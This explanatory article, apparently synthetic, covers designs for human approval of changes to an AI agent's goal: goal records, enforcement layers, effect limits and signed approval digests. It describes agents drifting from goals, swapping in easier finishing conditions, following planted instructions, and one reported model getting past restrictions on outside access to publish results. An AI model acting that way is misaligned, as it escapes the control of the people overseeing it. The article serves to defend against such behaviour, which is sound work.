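# Human approval of changes to an AI agent's goal

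## How an agent's goal is set and how it changes during a task

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps and chooses its own actions, such as searching files, running code or sending messages. Someone gives it a goal at the start. On a task that lasts for hours, the goal can change, sometimes because the person now wants something else and sometimes because the agent has begun to pursue an objective nobody gave it. Human approval of goal changes is a safeguard in which the agent may propose a new goal, but software outside the agent keeps the old one in force until an authorized person accepts the new one.

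Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use instead of following a fixed script. It works in a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting. The model's instructions and guardrails are supplied by software called a harness. The agent also has tools, such as email, a code repository or a payment system, and an environment in which it runs. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, count the harness, with its memory and tools, as part of the agent when considering what the agent may do. If the memory or tools have changed since a user authorised the agent, the same model can do different things.

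### Where an agent keeps its goal

An agent's goal is spread across several places. Part of it is in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator loads before any conversation begins, and part is in the user's request. The agent then writes itself a plan. On long tasks, it may also keep notes in memory, which can restate the goal in slightly different words.

Instructions in these places can conflict, and models differ in which one they follow. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt told them to maximise profit, and the user message that followed told them to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the system prompt in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely did. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but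 the test shows that where an instruction appears can strongly affect whether an agent follows it.

Some products now store the goal separately. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, a guide to the company's coding agent, describes a goal stored with one working thread, apart from the agent's general memory and the project's instructions. According to OpenAI's product documentation, the goal's text is both the opening prompt and the test of completion. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar command. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes a stored completion condition that a separate small model checks after each turn.

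### Plan, goal and goal record

Most changes during a task are to the agent's plan. One goal in the Codex guide is to bring a checkout service's response time below 120 milliseconds on a benchmark while the correctness tests keep passing. The agent can try a cache first or rewrite a query first without changing that goal. If it cut the response time from 180 to 135 milliseconds and declared the work finished, it would have replaced the goal with an easier one.

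To tell the two kinds of change apart, software needs the goal in a structured form, called a goal record. It has four parts: the outcome the agent is to achieve, the constraints it must respect, the effects it may cause, and the condition under which it is finished. An effect is a change the agent causes outside itself, such as a payment, a deletion or a sent message. The effect limit is the largest set of effects that a person has authorised for the task. A goal change is any edit to the goal record while the task is running, whereas a change of plan leaves all four parts unchanged.

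Users following the Codex guide provide much the same content, plus a rule for choosing the next attempt and a condition for giving up. They write the boundaries into the text that the model reads. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, instead turn the record into a formal contract that a separate program can check. The contract lists required final states, forbidden states, resource limits, open obligations, and permitted sequences of effects. They use sequences because order matters. In their example, code may be released only after a review.

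A change to an agent's plan can be hard to tell from a change to its goal. In an example from Anthropic, an agent submits the receipts from a business trip, and the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent pauses to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. This is a new step in the plan if the goal record already permits the agent to read the drive. Otherwise, the agent is asking for a wider goal record, even though the intended outcome is the same.

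In an invented example of a larger change, an engineer tells an agent at 09:00 to find out why a payments deployment failed in a test environment. The agent must not change anything in production, the live system that customers use, and its task ends when it delivers a report. At 10:20 the agent proposes to restore payments, redirect production traffic, and finish when production responds.

| Part of the goal record | 09:00, as given | 10:20, as proposed |
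|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Find out why the deployment failed in the test environment | Restore payments |
| Constraints | Change nothing in production | No bar on changing production |
| Permitted effects | Write a report | Redirect production traffic |
| Finishing condition | The report is delivered | Production responds |

Every row differs. The last is the easiest to overlook, but it matters a lot because a server can respond even when no payments go through. The example expands on a case in Zhu and Wang, where an agent diagnosing a failed deployment replaces its completion condition with "production responds" and leaves out a required review.

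### Four origins of a goal change

The simplest way a goal changes is that the user revises the request. For example, a traveller asks for a flight from Los Angeles to Boston, then rules out overnight flights, then allows them if daytime flights cost over $150 more. In *DYNAREV*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 181 web tasks with such revisions by taking existing tasks with fixed goals and holding back some of the requirements. In 76 tasks the revisions only add requirements, in 62 a revision replaces an earlier requirement outright, and in 43 it replaces one only if some condition holds on the website, such as the $150 price difference. Each revision arrives when the agent reaches a defined stage, such as seeing the first search results, so that agents working at different speeds get it at a comparable point. The agents had 100 steps per task.

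| Model | Tasks with every requirement met | Average share of requirements met | Fitting reaction right after a revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 43.1% | 69.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 42.5% | 73.5% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 39.2% | 60.4% | 68.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.5% | 68.1% | 68.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 28.2% | 59.8% | 68.8% |

The low success rates should not be attributed to revision itself. Zhang and colleagues gave the agents two versions of 30 of the tasks with added requirements, one stating everything upfront and the other revealing it bit by bit. Of the 150 pairs of model and task, 48 scored higher with revisions, 42 scored lower and 60 scored the same. They did not make this comparison for revisions that replace an earlier requirement, which are closest to the payments example. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has the highest success rate in the table, also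 served as the judge.

What the benchmark does establish is that a fitting first reaction says little about the end result. For Gemini, the agents finally satisfied 72.0% of the revised requirements where the next few actions had fitted the revision, and 69.6% where they had not. One agent worked out correctly that a cheaper option had become eligible and then chose the dearer one. Requirements from later revisions mostly fared worse: GPT-6.1 Sol met 63.1% of the requirements in the initial request and 28.5% of those in the fourth revision or later. (Fewer tasks run that long, and more of them come from the harder of the two task sources, so part of the fall may have nothing to do with revision.)

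Zhang and colleagues also tested different ways of giving the agent a revision, using DeepSeek's model on a subset of the tasks. Rewriting all the accumulated instructions into one current statement, while the agent carried on from the page it was on, raised the average share of requirements met from 64.7% to 71.8% and reduced the number of steps. Restarting the browser lowered the share to 58.6%. This is limited evidence, from one model, for keeping a single up-to-date goal record rather than a series of messages.

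Agents also set subgoals, which are intermediate objectives they derive to reach the goal they were given. Menon and colleagues give the example of a literature review as a step towards a finished research project. Agents couldn't complete long tasks without subgoals, and most subgoals don't change the goal record. A subgoal becomes a problem when the agent pursues it instead of the original goal, because the agent then takes actions that serve the subgoal but don't help complete the task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes search agents that keep researching a topic after they have found what they needed, and checking agents that reject results that already meet the task's requirements.

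Drift is harder to date because no one decides to change the goal; the agent's reading of its task shifts as the work goes on. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. The goal may be missing from the text the model is now working from, or it may still be there but attached to the wrong object. In the payments example, the sentence about production might have dropped out, or the agent might still have "the payments deployment" in view but take it to mean the live one. Codex shortens long sessions by summarising them and discarding details that seem less relevant, and a constraint could plausibly get lost that way.

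How often agents drift from their goal depends heavily on what happened earlier in the run. In the stock-trading simulation of Menon and colleagues, messages and market news pressured the agents to abandon their goal for 30 steps, and every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to it. The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Several continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted across all variants of the experiment. In another test, the researchers rewrote the system prompt partway through so that the correct behaviour was to switch goals, but Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently pursued the old one. Accumulated context can therefore lead an agent to abandon a goal that is still valid or to keep pursuing one that its operator has withdrawn.

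The remaining origin is prompt injection, which Anthropic describes as malicious instructions hidden in content that the agent is asked to process, such as an email telling it to forward other emails to a stranger. Zhang and Zhang add that if the agent stores a web page or a tool's output as a note or a reusable rule, the planted instruction can affect its actions much later, when nothing suspicious is visible.

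### Why the origins look alike to software

The 10:20 proposal could have come about in any of these ways. The engineer may have told the agent in the chat that customers could not pay and that it should get things running again. Perhaps the agent reasoned that sending live traffic through a repaired version was the quickest test of its diagnosis. The software may have summarised the session twice by then and lost the line about production. Or a support ticket may have contained a planted instruction to switch the traffic over. In each case, the software receives the same edit to the same four fields, followed by the same call to the routing tool under the same credentials. The agent's explanation is little help in telling these causes apart, since the agent may sincerely report a planted instruction as the user's wish.

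A person with the full log and an hour to spare could often work out which it was, but this is harder for software that has to decide immediately. A language model takes in its instructions, the user's messages, documents and tool results as one run of text, and its output doesn't reliably show which part prompted it. Zhu and Wang therefore give the agent's free-form text no authority. Looking at one action at a time isn't enough either, because the call that redirects traffic is identical before and after the required review. Inspecting the agent may also reveal nothing. Zhang and Zhang point out that moving from testing to deployment makes the next action far more consequential, while the model, the harness and the list of tools stay the same.

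One documented case fits none of the four origins neatly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports on limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. But the evaluation used a public benchmark whose instructions ask participants to submit results to a public code repository. The model followed the benchmark's instructions instead, and got past restrictions on outside access to do so. Those instructions were ordinary rules for taking part, not text someone had planted. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries.

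OpenAI paused access to the model after this and similar incidents. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and trained them to improve. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It gives no counts, and it was assessing its own system. More generally, OpenAI argues that each step can look acceptable on its own while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. That is a reason to have a person approve the goal as well as each action. It does not show that approval of goal changes would have stopped this model, because OpenAI relied on monitoring and training, and a person cannot refuse a new goal that the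 model never announces.

### Who does what in an approval

An approval therefore needs three roles, and the agent should have only one of them. The agent requests a goal change. The approver, a person with authority over the matter, accepts or refuses it. The enforcement layer, software outside the agent's control, applies the decision by checking each goal change and each effect before allowing it. An agent that also decided would be approving its own request, and one that also applied the decision could apply something other than what the person had accepted. Zhu and Wang divide the work this way, with an untrusted planner, a trusted person who approves the contract and a checker outside the planner. Zhang and Zhang also require a monitor that the agent cannot modify.

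Codex partly follows this division. The model can start a goal and mark it complete when the evidence supports that, but only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear a goal. The guide recommends that users review a drafted goal before activating it, but it doesn't describe a similar review for edits to a goal that is already running.

In the payments example, the agent submits its edit at 10:20 and can continue the diagnosis while it waits for a decision. The enforcement layer still enforces the 09:00 record, so a call to redirect production traffic fails even if the agent's plan now includes it. If the approver refuses the edit, the agent must still give the engineer a report.

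## Which goal changes need a person's approval

An agent that asked a person about every subgoal would be of little use on a long task. The enforcement layer therefore needs a rule for deciding which changes to hold for the approver, while letting most through. Two preprints from 2026 each offer one. Zhu and Wang test whether a change stays inside the approved task. Zhang and Zhang set a fixed limit on what an agent may do and let its authority vary below that limit.

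### Why checking each tool call is not enough

The usual safeguard checks tool calls one at a time and allows any series of calls that are each permitted. Zhu and Wang show how this fails by comparing two runs of their failed-deployment task that end in the same action. The agent may select unreviewed code, record a review, and route production traffic to the selected code, but production traffic must never go to code that nobody has reviewed. In the safe run, the agent records a review after selecting the code and before routing the traffic. In the unsafe run, it routes the traffic without recording a review.

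A checker that has only a list of permitted actions must treat both routing requests alike. Allowing them can put customers on unreviewed code, but refusing them blocks the legitimate release. Checking the final state catches the unsafe run only after the traffic has moved.

The same thing can happen with data. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. An instruction planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent later asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both approved, but the message would disclose the invoice rows the user wanted to withhold.

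People who approve one call at a time miss this too. Hossain and colleagues showed 20 volunteers a conventional prompt that briefly described the next action and gave no history. The volunteers approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55.0%). Some of those requests broke a rule that was evident from the request alone, so missing history can't explain all of the approvals. The analysis was also exploratory.

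Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) prove in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that permission for each step does not guarantee permission for the steps combined. In 22 of 60 runs with a live agent, the agent took steps that each passed their own check but together went beyond what the user had consented to. A guard that tracked the combination of steps eliminated these failures, while one that checked only the user's intent made no measurable difference. In an offline audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every kind of failure. Pandey and colleagues credit this to the model's own behaviour, since no monitor had caught anything.

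### Changes that stay inside the approved task

Zhu and Wang use the name root contract for the goal record that a person approves at the start. When the agent wants to add or replace a subgoal, their checker compares the change with this contract:

1. The agent submits the change in structured form, with evidence that it fits and with the versions of the task and policy that it relied on.
2. The checker confirms that the new subgoal belongs under the approved task and that its parent goal is still active.
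3. It works out every sequence of effects that could follow, including work left over from the parent goal. The parent goal and the contract must still permit each sequence, given what the agent has already done.
4. It checks the state after every step of every sequence, and none of these states may be forbidden.
5. It compares the resources the subgoal would use with those of the parent goal and the contract. It also checks that open obligations, such as a review, stay open until trusted evidence shows that someone has met them.
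6. It checks that finishing the subgoal, together with the remaining work, would satisfy the parent goal's finishing condition.

If the change passes all of this, it takes effect without a person. The third step can be written as

K_Δ ⊆ K_p ∩ t⁻¹L_C

Here L_C is the set of effect sequences that the contract permits, t is what the agent has done so far, and t⁻¹L_C is the set of sequences that may still follow. K_p is what the parent goal still allows, and K_Δ is everything the agent might do under the change. In the unsafe run, t is "select unreviewed code", and the contract lets the agent route traffic only after recording a review. The agent's new plan starts by routing traffic. That sequence isn't permitted, so the checker refuses the plan before the agent calls the routing tool.

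The comparison starts from the agent's current position, which matters when the agent replans after a failure. The agent may choose another method, but its new plan can't regain resources or drop the review.

The agent's explanation of why the change serves the user has no authority here either, and the system keeps it only for later audit. The agent's evidence can never justify a change to the root contract. To change it, the person has to authorise a new contract, which starts a new execution. Work already done carries over only if the new contract explicitly accepts it.

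The checker returns Allow, Deny, Indeterminate or Reauthorize, and only Allow puts the change into effect. It returns Deny when it has a concrete counterexample, such as a sequence that reaches a forbidden state, or when the proposal doesn't match the structure of the approved task. It returns Indeterminate when it can't decide, for example because an observation is missing or the plan is too large to enumerate. It returns Reauthorize when the policy or a relevant fact has changed since the agent prepared its evidence. Execution then stops until the checker has checked the plan again under current conditions. Operators can choose which of these changes a person must also authorise.

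Deny and Indeterminate both block the change but call for different responses. After Deny, the agent can look for another plan within the task or ask the person for a new contract. After Indeterminate, the operator can describe the situation more precisely to the checker or take the question to the person. Hossain and colleagues also keep "unknown" separate from "violation" in their monitor, so the reviewer can see when evidence is missing.

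### What the 96 cases establish

Zhu and Wang tested their implementation on 48 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair had the same contract, starting state and tools, but differed in whether the agent's change stayed inside the task (benign) or not (drifted). They also ran simpler controls on the same pairs, and every control completed all 48 benign cases.

| Control | Drifted cases reaching a forbidden state | Drifted cases stopped in time |
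|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | 33 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| Each step checked against a declared purpose | 33 of 48 | 9 of 48 |
| Final state checked | 33 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| Full history and planned continuation checked | 0 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Zhu and Wang's complete rule | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

The complete rule denied 43 of the drifted cases and sent five back for reauthorisation. In 38 cases it refused the change before the agent had caused any effect. The most informative comparison is in the fourth row, where a check of history and planned continuation was enough to avoid every forbidden state. The benefit of the rest of the rule therefore comes from the remaining 11 cases. In five of them the agent widened its resources, in five it relied on outdated evidence, and in one it combined subgoals without showing how they fitted together.

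These results show that the software follows its specification. Zhu and Wang wrote the drifted cases themselves, and no language model proposed the changes, so the test can't show how often real agents propose bad changes or how well the rule works in a messy environment. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from. In a less controlled evaluation, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it also blocked actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

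The guarantee behind the rule also has conditions. Someone must describe the domain as a finite set of states and effects. The implementation accepts at most 64 retained goals and sequences of up to 64 effects, and it returns Indeterminate for anything larger. The checker, its record of the current state, and the component that carries out effects must all be trustworthy, and every protected effect must pass through that component. The model has only one person in authority and rejects combinations of tasks that different people approved. An agent can also get stuck, because repeated ambiguous proposals lead to repeated refusals.

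A checker can miss some violations even with a complete record of the run. In an example from Pandey and colleagues, a scheduling assistant is allowed to reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose it offers different free slots depending on whether a busy period is an ordinary meeting or a confidential interview. Each set of offers looks fine on its own, and the leak appears only when someone compares two runs that differ only in the reason. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects none of these violations. This limit also applies to Zhu and Wang's checker, which works on one run at a time.

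### A limit on effects that the agent cannot raise

Zhang and Zhang start from a different problem, which is that the agent may change while an authorisation is in force. In their model a grant, the stored record of what the user authorised, fixes an effect limit B, an initial authority within B, and a list of changes that the grant may survive. The agent's authority can move during the task, but the software always applies

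P_t = P_proposed ∩ B

where P_t is the set of effects permitted at time t and P_proposed is the set proposed for that moment. Suppose a user sets B to editing files, running tests and pushing code to a shared branch, and the agent starts with only the first two. Later the software proposes adding both pushing and deployment. The intersection with B keeps pushing and removes deployment. Even pushing becomes active only if the evidence condition that the grant sets for expansions holds, for example that the tests have passed. Giving up authority needs no evidence.

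If a change isn't on the list of survivable changes, the software suspends the grant before the next protected action, even when every permitted effect is still inside B. For instance, the user may have authorised an agent running on one company's model. Switching to another provider could leave the permitted effects identical but put a different agent in charge of them. Zhang and Zhang sort the changes worth watching into six classes, which can overlap.

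| Class of change | Example | Why the old grant may no longer fit |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | New model, instructions or persistent memory | Something different now selects the actions |
| Capability | New tool, network access or credential | The agent may be able to cause new effects |
| Delegation | New subagent | The user never evaluated the subagent |
| Task or phase | From drafting a message to sending it | The next action has greater consequences |
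| Trust context | A web page becomes a lasting instruction | Outside text may redirect the agent |
| Enforcement | Weaker sandbox, logging or approval policy | The original safeguards no longer hold |

The main result is a non-amplification theorem, which says that no change to the agent can produce a protected effect outside the limits the user has issued. The proof is a chain of inclusions for each action the software admits:

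actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ P_t ⊆ B

Each link depends on an assumption. The enforcement layer must mediate every protected effect, and an action must never do more than the request the layer checked. A subagent must not receive more authority than its parent has. The agent must have no way to modify the enforcement layer.

The second assumption is the easiest to break by accident. Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which the agent's software loads a networked tool without notifying the enforcement layer. The agent then runs a permitted test, and the output goes to a remote server. The enforcement layer has applied its rule correctly but to outdated information, and this can happen any number of times.

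Making every effect pass through a check is also harder than it sounds. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reads an invitation and then sends an email based on it. A check wrapped around the email tool has the recipient's address but no record that it came from the invitation. A check in the software that coordinates the agent can have both the address and its source, but a call may bypass it. Only a check at the email service itself can be guaranteed to block such a call.

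The theorem bounds individual effects but does not rule out other harms. For example, an agent that reads a secret and later sends an apparently unrelated message may stay inside B at both steps and still disclose the secret. Zhang and Zhang present their work as a formalisation and have not yet tested it on running agents.

They don't let evidence raise B because the agent can often produce the evidence itself. Test results, error rates and records of completed tasks usually come from the same session that would gain the extra authority. An agent influenced by a planted instruction can still pass its tests, because coding ability doesn't imply resistance to manipulation. If B is fixed, wholly corrupted evidence can at most give the agent all of B, which the user had already accepted. If good performance could raise B, the real limit would be the highest level the agent could reach through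 its own conduct. Evidence can support a bound tighter than B only if part of that evidence is outside the agent's control, such as an independent evaluation or a person's fresh signature.

### Narrowing and widening

*Progent* (2025), a system for controlling agents' privileges, requires explicit approval only for policy changes that expand what an agent may do. When a language model proposes a new tool policy, a logic solver checks whether it permits anything that the old one did not. If the new policy only narrows the old one, for example by restricting Slack messages to one recipient, the system applies it automatically. Someone who manipulates the model that writes the policies can therefore make it request more authority, but can't obtain that authority without approval.

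Progent's rule is stricter than Zhang and Zhang's in one respect. Under Progent, an agent that has given up a permission needs approval to get it back. Under Zhang and Zhang's model, it needs only suitable evidence, provided that the permission lies inside B. Their model interrupts people less, but someone has to choose B well at the start, and they offer no general method for doing so. A high B weakens the guarantee, and a low one interrupts useful work.

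A change can also need approval even if it narrows the agent's permissions. In Zhu and Wang's example, the unsafe run uses fewer kinds of action than the safe one because it leaves out the review. Swapping the goal for an easier one can also need approval, even though stopping early requires no new permission. Deciding which changes need approval therefore requires checking the order of actions and the finishing condition as well as comparing permissions.

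*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes further conditions for a subgoal that an agent adopts without asking its owner. Besides staying within the existing goals and adding no permissions, the subgoal must have measurable success criteria, a limit on time or budget, and a way to reverse it. The owner decides on changes to the agent's founding mission, privacy policy, intended users, maximum autonomy or external impact. This is a position paper with no implementation, but reversibility is a useful addition because neither of the two main models requires it.

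### The payments example under both models

The engineer's 09:00 goal record permits one effect, writing a report, and forbids any change to production. Both models let ordinary diagnostic work continue and stop the 10:20 proposal, but they differ on two other possible changes.

| Change during the task | Zhu and Wang | Zhang and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the failed deployment's logs with earlier ones, then report | Allow | Inside the limit |
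| Redirect production traffic | Deny | Outside the limit |
| Stop once the test environment responds, without a report | Deny, because the finishing condition fails | Inside the limit, so only a separate check of the goal could stop it |
| Continue the diagnosis on another provider's model | No new decision, since the checker trusts no planner | Suspended unless the grant lists this change |

In Zhu and Wang's model, the 10:20 proposal fails two checks. No permitted sequence includes redirecting production traffic, and "production responds" doesn't guarantee that the engineer receives a report. The agent's explanation that customers can't pay affects neither check, even if it is true. If the engineer wants the agent to restore payments, she has to approve a new root contract and say whether it admits the work done since 09:00.

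In Zhang and Zhang's model, B contains only the report, so the intersection removes the redirection and leaves the rest of the agent's authority unchanged. To allow the redirection, the engineer would have to issue a new grant with a larger B. If the agent's work moved from testing into production, that would also be a change of phase, so the grant would lapse unless it listed that change.

The two models work best together. An effect limit is simple to state and holds even if the agent's goal has drifted, but it allows the agent to take permitted actions in a bad order unless the grant adds conditions on phases. Zhu and Wang's contract covers order and completion, but it requires a much more detailed description of the task.

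### Goals written in ordinary language

Both models need a goal record precise enough for software to compare, but people write goals in ordinary sentences. "Change nothing in production" leaves open whether the agent may restart a service that the test environment and production share. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a faithful translation as one that would lead to the same decision as the original sentence in every situation the system could reach, and notes that nobody can check this directly because the sentence itself is ambiguous. Existing systems typically use a language model to do the translation and do not validate the result.

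*Argus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents on long tasks, points out that for some work, nobody may be able to state the objective precisely at the start. In a research project, the evidence gathered along the way shows what would count as success. The system keeps the person's overall intent fixed but allows refinements to the working objective, constraints and tests, and it refers points that require human authority to an expert. The paper also warns that an objective open to revision can degrade into whatever the agent can finish.

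Zhu and Wang reply that their checker was never meant to interpret language. A model may draft the contract from the user's request, but the draft has no authority until the person or a trusted policy service approves the structured version. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) also separates drafting from approval for requests to an organisation's help desk, because the language model may translate a request wrongly. Zhang and Zhang concede that deciding whether an action serves a goal may require a judgement about meaning. Their effect limit doesn't depend on that judgement, so a mistake about the goal can't take the agent outside B.

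This answers the objection about enforcement, but the result depends heavily on what the person approves. If the draft bars changes to the payment service but omits the traffic router, the checker will enforce the wrong contract. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) partly addresses this problem with two requirements for translating a policy into formal rules. Coverage means that every relevant requirement in the original appears in the rules, and faithfulness means that each rule has a requirement to justify it. The method splits the original into numbered requirements and links every rule to one of them. A translator that hasn't seen the original then turns each rule back into ordinary language, and any discrepancy reveals a possible error. The last step compares the rules' decisions with a language model's reading of the original policy. Agreement shows that the rules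 match the model's interpretation, which may differ from what the person meant.

The reply is weaker for open-ended work. If the objective changes every hour, an agent with a detailed contract would need new approval every hour, while a vague contract would permit almost anything. It is usually easier to decide in advance which effects to allow than what the outcome should be. A person who can't yet say what a research project should find can still say that the agent may not spend money or publish anything. A fixed effect limit is therefore workable even where a full goal record isn't, though it won't reveal that the agent has settled for an easier question.

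### Approving a goal does not approve every later action

Suppose that at 10:25 the engineer accepts an amended proposal. The agent may now restore payments and redirect production traffic once, after a colleague has reviewed the repair, and the task ends when a test payment goes through. At 10:40 the agent calls the routing tool, but the colleague hasn't finished the review. The enforcement layer should refuse the call, even though the engineer has approved the goal and this kind of action.

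For this reason, Zhu and Wang check every effect separately. Before each effect, their software compares the request with the current goal and what has happened so far, then reserves that exact effect for a single use. It carries out the effect only if the request still matches the reservation and no relevant policy or fact has changed since. In the five drifted cases that tested this stage, the agent performed the permitted first steps of a task and then attempted a step out of order. The software denied that step each time. Zhang and Zhang also check each action's requested effects against P_t, no matter how the agent came to hold its current goal.

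A tool may also fail to enforce the limits of an approval that was recorded correctly. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) treats stating the user's authorisation correctly and preserving it during execution as separate obligations. In its example, a user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice, and the policy correctly records the content and the recipient. A tool that checks only the agent's credential could still let through a message that the policy forbids.

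Software can check the actions that the new goal record covers, so the engineer doesn't have to confirm each one in person. To save the approver's attention, an operator can reserve individual confirmation for the riskiest actions. An action outside the record needs further authorisation. Zhu and Wang's permitted sequences specify how often an action may occur as well as its order, so the engineer's approval of one redirection doesn't cover a second. If the first attempt fails, the agent has to ask before trying again.

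## Tying an approval to one exact goal change

An approval protects the agent's goal only if the enforcement layer applies the same change that the person accepted. Suppose that at 10:25 the engineer's screen shows a one-line summary, "restore payments once a colleague has reviewed the repair", and she accepts. The software records that she approved the proposal, then applies whatever the proposal contains by then. If it still contains the 10:20 version, the agent may redirect production traffic without the review described in the summary, and stop as soon as production responds.

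Some agent products allow a call to change after a person has approved it. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, audited ten runtimes, the software packages developers use to run agents. They could test eight approval mechanisms for whether the approved call stayed fixed until it ran. Three passed, one passed in part, and four failed.

### The precedent in payment law

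Online banking has the same problem, because someone can change the payee after the payer approves a transfer but before the bank carries it out. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires a safeguard called dynamic linking. When a payer authorises a remote payment, the payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code. The provider may accept a code only once, and it must ensure that nobody can forge a code or derive a new one from an old one. It must also protect the information on the payer's screen.

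The regulation does not prescribe a technology for the code. Its recitals (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018) mention one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible bases. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that the payer's own device does not have to compute the code.

For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees. As worded, this requirement doesn't make the code specify how much each payee receives, so it gives less protection than tying the approval to each payee's amount would.

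The consolidated text of September 2023 leaves the wording of the dynamic-linking article unchanged. The Council adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation in October 2026, as Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports, and Parliament provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December. Even if Parliament agrees, most of the PSD3/PSR package won't apply until late 2028 or 2029, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026).

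### From a goal record to a digest

The amount and payee cover most of what matters about a payment, but a goal change has more parts. The usual method is therefore to write all the parts into one record and bind the approval to that record's digest.

The enforcement layer first puts the record into canonical form, a single agreed way of writing the same content. Two programs may write the same goal record with different field order or spacing, and a hash function, which works on the exact characters, would return two unrelated digests. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published specification, fixes the field order, spacing and number format.

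Small departures from the scheme can change the digest. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which Kodathala and colleagues also tested, writes decimal numbers the way Python does. Three of five sample numbers would have given a different digest in a checker written in another language, so the checker would have refused a good approval. That is safer than accepting a bad one, but it would still delay the work.

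Canonical form also has to specify what names refer to. The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built converts file paths to full paths and email addresses to lower case, and it rejects any argument that the tool's definition doesn't list. A goal record should replace "production" with the identifier of a particular system. Otherwise the digest could stay the same even if "production" later referred to a different system.

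A hash function such as SHA-256 then turns the canonical text into a 256-bit digest. Changing a single character gives a different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest. The approver's device signs the digest, so the signature covers every field.

Kodathala and colleagues leave the agent's explanation out of the record, so the agent can't use it to add a permission to the approval, and rewording it doesn't invalidate the approval. But the signature isn't evidence of what the agent told the approver.

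### What the approval has to cover

The table shows the record for the change the engineer accepted at 10:25. The software would compute each digest in the table from the item itself.

| Field | In the payments example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The diagnosis she started at 09:00 | The change applies to another task she supervises |
| Old goal | The 09:00 goal record, by digest and revision number | The change overwrites a restriction that someone has added since |
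| New outcome | Restore payments | The agent pursues a different outcome |
| Constraints | A colleague reviews the repair before production traffic moves | The review drops out |
| Effect limit | Write a report; redirect production traffic once | The agent redirects traffic repeatedly |
| Finishing condition | A test payment goes through | The agent stops when production responds |
| Requesting agent | The diagnosis agent in its current configuration | Another agent uses the approval |
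| Approver | The engineer, by her registered key | Nobody can check that the person had authority over production |
| Policy version | The approval rules in force at 10:25 | The change escapes a stricter rule introduced since |
| State of affected systems | The digest of the repaired version and the current traffic route | Customers reach a version she never considered |
| Nonce | A random value issued for this request | The software applies the change twice |
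| Expiry | 10:35 | The approval still works next week |

This list combines several designs, none of which binds all twelve fields in a person's signature on a goal change. In Zhu and Wang's system, the agent's evidence for a new subgoal includes the task and policy versions, a hash of the exact edit, the revision of the parent goal and the version of the system state. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* describe a shorter record containing a digest of the intended action, the approver, the times of issue and expiry, and a nonce.

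The policy version belongs in the record because, as Zhang and Zhang argue, a grant may no longer be safe once its safeguards have changed. The version is easy to overlook because it isn't part of the goal.

If the state field covered the whole state of a busy production system, the approval would be out of date within seconds. Zhu and Wang count only changes to facts on which the authorisation depends. In the UT Austin slides, an approval to publish a make-up quiz depends on the quiz still being unpublished and no student having attempted it. The software rechecks both facts immediately before publishing.

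The old goal needs a revision number as well as a digest. If the engineer withdraws the new goal at 10:30 and restores the 09:00 record word for word, the digest of the current goal matches the old approval again. A revision number that only increases, as in Zhu and Wang's design, shows that the goal has changed since the approval.

### Signing the record and checking it

Let R be the record with its twelve fields, C the conversion to canonical form, H the hash function and sk the approver's private key. The digest d and the signature σ are

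d = H(C(R))

σ = Sign(sk, d)

The record and the signature together form the grant. When the agent asks to apply the change, the enforcement layer does the following:

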